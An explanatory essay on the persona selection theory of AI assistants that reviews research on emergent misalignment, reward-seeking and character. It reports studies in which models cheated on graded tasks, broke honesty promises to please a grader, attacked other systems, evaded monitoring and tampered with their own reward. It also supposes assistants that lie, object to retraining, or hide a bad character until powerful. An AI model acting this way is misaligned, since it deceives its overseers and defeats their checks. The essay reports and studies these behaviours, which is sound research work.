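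The theory predicts that training on any example that pairs a question x with an answer y will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

To see how this could work, suppose a model assigns probabilities to three possible characters for the Assistant: 99% to an honest and competent programmer, 0.9% to a careless one and 0.1% to a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, they add a security flaw 1%, 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. After each flawed answer, the model applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each character's probability by the chance that this character would have written the answer, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100%.

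| Flawed answers so far | Honest and competent | Careless | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| 2 | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

Now suppose the user asks for flawed code to show to a class. All three characters would supply it, say 95% of the time, so the answer doesn't change the probability that any one of them is speaking. Marks and colleagues explain Betley's second control this way. Developers already use this effect deliberately in "inoculation prompting". If they expect a training task to reward an undesirable behaviour, they word the prompt to permit it.

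Other results fit the same pattern. Models trained to use nineteenth-century names for birds began to answer other questions as if they lived in that century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without showing it any German replies. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

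The calculation also shows a weakness in the theory. Much insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know any better. If the careless programmer in the example also added a flaw 80% of the time, carelessness would remain nine times as likely as malice no matter how many examples the model was trained on, and the theory would predict a sloppy assistant rather than an evil one. Nobody had measured these probabilities beforehand, so the theory could probably have explained either result. The bird names are better evidence because it is hard to think of a large group of modern writers who use them.

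A prediction made in advance would be even better evidence, and Marks and colleagues cite one experiment that comes close. If a model learns characters from text, adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to that text should make the eventual assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones should make it behave worse. Tice and colleagues found both effects in 2026.

### Two reasons to reason about a person

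Marks and colleagues give two reasons why anthropomorphic reasoning can be valid. The first is that the Assistant is something like a character in a story. Readers can discuss what Hamlet wants without attributing desires to the text of the play. Similarly, a user can reason about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, because the network has to represent them to generate what the Assistant would say. For example, if the Assistant generally refuses harmful requests, we can predict that it will also object to retraining that would make it comply.

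The second reason concerns how training changes the character. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. When a user asks about them, the assistant could answer "I don't know" or "I can't say." Both answers protect the secret, but the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. Marks and colleagues compare this with raising children, who learn to bully when praised for bullying but learn to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

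This kind of reasoning answers part of Yudkowsky's objection to anthropomorphism. He asked for a specific reason to expect a human trait in a machine, and the persona selection model gives one, which is that the network learned the trait to predict people. The model also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case against expecting vengeful AIs, because a network without human circuitry could still behave vengefully if it predicts that a character in the Assistant's position would feel mistreated. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

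The same reasoning applies to emotional language. Claude models express distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful content, and joy after fixing a difficult bug. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such expressions. They suggest that the network predicts what a person would express in the same situation.

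On this account, the word "panic" can help an observer predict that the model will play badly, as it would for a human player, even if the model feels nothing. Training an assistant to deny having emotions may also backfire, because the network might learn to play a character who has emotions and hides them.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Language models also make mistakes that don't seem to fit any human character. Some have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, even though they could solve much harder problems. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 once concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered no, and then apologised and changed its answer to yes.

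Marks and colleagues reply by distinguishing the author from the character. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the correct temperature. In either case, the author is trying to write a believable character. The line would count against the theory only if it served another purpose, such as sending the reader a coded message. They think strange arithmetic usually results from the network's limited ability to portray a knowledgeable assistant.

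This fits Claude's false claim that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59. A human baseline was a good guide to what the character would say but a poor guide to how the network worked.

However, the reply makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behavior counts as evidence for the persona, while strange behavior can be explained as a failed attempt to portray it. That explanation is most convincing when someone can check it separately, for instance by showing that the network lacks the relevant knowledge whichever character it portrays.

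Sometimes a chatbot stops acting as a character at all. When researchers asked one to repeat a single word over and over, it eventually produced text that resembled its training data. A person might get bored and stop or complain, but would not start reciting web pages.

### Does anything besides the character have goals?

If all of an assistant's goals belong to the Assistant, then making the system safe largely means giving it a good character. Marks and colleagues don't know whether this is so, and they describe a range of views:

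- **The operating system.** The network is like a neutral simulator and the Assistant like a person inside the simulation. Only the simulated person pursues goals.
- **The router.** Post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to use. It may pursue a goal of its own in effect, such as keeping users engaged, although every reply still sounds like some character.
- **The shoggoth.** The network itself has goals, perhaps very strange ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. The name comes from a shapeless monster in horror fiction.

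On the router view, a system could deceive people without portraying a dishonest character. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever someone mentions the Olympics. A test that looked for signs of lying in the character's "thoughts" could miss the second method.

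There are reasons to expect that a trained model's behavior comes mostly from the characters it can simulate. A base model can already simulate people pursuing all kinds of goals, and training can usually adapt an existing mechanism more easily than build a new one. Much of the evidence from inside networks supports this view. Lu and colleagues found in 2025 that the direction of activity that marks the Assistant already exists in base models, where it corresponds to helpful, professional people. In one study, under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new.

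On the other hand, AlphaZero learned to try to win without any human characters to imitate. So reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, and developers now train language models with far more of it than they used to.

### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues report an experiment that is hard to explain through the Assistant alone. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. On heads, the assistant must work out the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice. On tails, it must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. In earlier tests, the first task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often preferred, and the second was among those it least preferred. The message ended just before the result of the flip, and the researchers had the model continue the text.

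It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. If we count only those two continuations, the share of heads is

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

The researchers repeated the test with five preferred and five dispreferred tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, which gives 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 versions. The post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task in most versions. The base model usually stayed near 50%.

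The model favoured the dice problem when predicting a missing word in the user's message, where the user was reporting how a coin had landed. This preference would be unremarkable if the Assistant had been choosing, but a fair coin doesn't favour Claude's preferences, and a good predictor of text shouldn't predict that it will. Somehow, a trait of the Assistant had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

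Each view can explain the result. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, post-training may have strengthened those preferences in every character, including the user. Or the network may have learned to write stories in which events go the Assistant's way, in which case no character is responsible for how the coin lands.

A more ordinary possibility is that post-training made the network avoid any text that leads towards serious harm, whoever is speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when it has to continue instructions for making anthrax, even outside a conversation. A coin flip between two harmless tasks, one of which Claude strongly prefers, would help distinguish a general avoidance of harm from a preference about outcomes.

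Whatever the cause, the result shows that the post-trained network is no longer a neutral predictor simulating a character. If asked to forecast an event, such a model could give an answer biased towards what the Assistant would like to happen.

### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to seek high scores from whatever program grades its answers, called the grader. Normally the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that seeks high scores behaves like one that tries to do what the developers intend. In CoinRun, researchers could separate two goals by moving the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated seeking high scores from following the developers' intent by changing what a model believed.

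The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the models had no example to imitate. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

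The researchers applied this to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. It could behave honestly, but mostly did so when it had learned that honesty would score well.

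Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on 14 coding tests, in which two parties disagreed about trivial matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other parties, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

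The study covers one training run, mostly on coding, and o3 came out in 2025. The documents may also have influenced the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. But the method clearly improves on reading a model's stated reasons, because it tests whether a belief about the grader changes the behaviour.

Reward-seeking does not by itself refute the persona selection model. Many students write what they think the examiner wants to read, so a network could seek reward by portraying a familiar type of person. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a model seeks a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the result makes good behaviour weaker evidence of good character, because a reward-seeking model that recognises a test of its character may behave well in order to pass.

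### A cheat who is otherwise well behaved

If training on flawed code makes a model generally malicious, training it to cheat might do the same. Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested this in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by training a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked other computer systems, tried to evade monitoring and was willing to tamper with its own reward, all to get a better score. Before this training, it had never launched an unauthorised attack.

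But the model appeared to behave well when it saw no sign of a grader and misbehaving wouldn't raise its score. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with Betley's result, where one bad habit affected everything the model did. The essay suggests a model may treat cheating on a graded task much as it treats writing insecure code for a class, as behaviour that has an excuse and implies nothing about its character elsewhere.

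But the evidence is mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that an earlier Anthropic study from 2025 found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues found something in between, with more deception but no broad malice.

The persona selection model can accommodate all three results. Some people who cheat on a test are thoroughly dishonest, while others regard tests as a game, and we can't yet use the theory to predict which kind a given training run will select.

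A model may also have different characters in different situations. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a pattern of activity that distinguishes prompts mentioning automatic grading from prompts mentioning a human judge. Adding this pattern to the open model Qwen3.6-27B changed how often it lied, cheated and chose violent actions. The researchers are unsure how to interpret this. If models do have separate characters, a friendly conversation with an assistant is weak evidence of how it will behave when it works alone on a graded task.

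Other oddities may express no character or goal. The writer nostalgebraist argues in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* that much strange behaviour in everyday use is leftover habits that happened to earn rewards in training. For example, models keep writing in a headline-like style even after a user asks them to stop. One critic replies that the evidence increasingly favours reward-seeking. Both could be partly right, since the habits appear in ordinary conversations and the elaborate cheating appears mostly in graded tasks.

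### Why reward-seeking might spread

Researchers have begun to describe how traits spread in training with ideas from evolutionary genetics. In the six-gene calculation, the spread of a gene depended on how common it was and how much it helped. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar rule for behaviours during reinforcement learning:

change per batch = learning constant × prevalence × average advantage

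Here prevalence is how often the model already shows a behaviour, and advantage is how much better than average that behaviour scores. Suppose one behaviour appears in half of a model's answers with an advantage of 0.01, and another appears in one answer in 1,000 with an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying prevalence by advantage gives 0.005 for the first and 0.0005 for the second, so training initially reinforces the common behaviour ten times as strongly, even though its advantage is much smaller.

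The researchers fitted the learning constant on a single run, then used the same approach to predict how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. They also found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning was informative, but that the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically afterwards. This supports both sides of the argument about personas, because training works on the traits a model already has but can make a rare one common.

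A trait can even spread without being useful. If a model's cheerful answers happen to be correct more often than its gloomy ones, rewarding correct answers will also make it more cheerful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on a model trained to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards based only on the answer. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its association with reproductive success, accurately described how features inside the network changed over 20 training steps.

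Reward-seeking also has the advantage that it can work on almost any graded task. Suppose developers run 10,000 training episodes. A trick that suits only one kind of task gets about 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are 10 kinds of task, but only about 10 chances if there are 1,000 kinds. The general strategy of working out what the grader rewards gets 10,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a simple mathematical model. Even when reward-seeking starts out very rare, it can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

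This is a problem for developers, because more varied training was the fix for CoinRun. Moving the coin around wouldn't discourage an agent that had learned to seek the reward itself, because it would go wherever the coin was to get the reward.

However, the argument applies to every strategy that works widely. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one reader points out that arithmetic also works widely. Trying to do what the user actually wants does too, provided that graders reward it reliably. Reward-seeking gets more reward than this only where graders make mistakes, so developers have a strong reason to find and correct those mistakes.

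### Characters beyond the training text

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true today but argues that it will fail for a superintelligence. Human writing contains no real example of a kind superintelligence, so a network that becomes far more intelligent through reinforcement learning will have to extrapolate the Assistant's character to situations that no character in its training text has faced. People's values change as they learn and reflect, but a model trained on vast numbers of programming and mathematics problems develops differently, so the post predicts that it will end up with different values, even if it started with a fairly accurate copy of ours.

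In the comments, one reader replies that people who greatly increased their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another expects the traits that developers strengthen along the way to persist, since the model would never have to start predicting a superintelligence from scratch. On that view, the danger is a character that was bad all along and hid it until it became powerful.

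Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training might weaken the role of personas, but they had not noticed this in 2025, even though developers greatly increased post-training that year. The o3 results suggest that a model's priorities can change considerably within a single run, but that run lacked the training developers normally use to maintain a good character. A more direct test would repeat Højmark's method at several points in a run that mixed both kinds of training.

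The two sides also expect different dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange drives, which Carlsmith finds plausible but not necessarily fatal. If personas continue to control how models behave, trouble is more likely to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting these, because human writing contains many examples of them.

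### Claude's constitution

The training text also contains AI characters. When a prompt began a thought about a secret goal, Claude Opus 4 completed it with "making paperclips", the standard example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The network had learned that the Assistant was an AI and gave it the kind of secret that AIs in stories have.

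Fiction offers few good models for an AI, and an ordinary kind person isn't quite the right model either. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once promised to deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A helpful person could reasonably offer this, but Claude has no body.

Anthropic wrote a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have. Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new archetype, a kind of character that the training text did not already contain. They list traits this character might need that are rare in people and in fiction: uncertainty about its own nature, ease with being switched off or modified, the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself, and comfort with having no lasting memories. Developers can write stories about AIs with these traits, add the stories to the training data, and then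 use post-training to bring the character out.

If this works, a human baseline will become less reliable for those traits. Most people would object to losing their memory every evening, so a network that learned only from people might portray an Assistant who objects too. A network that had also learned from the new stories might portray an Assistant who doesn't object, and we would then predict its behavior wrongly if we asked how a person would feel.
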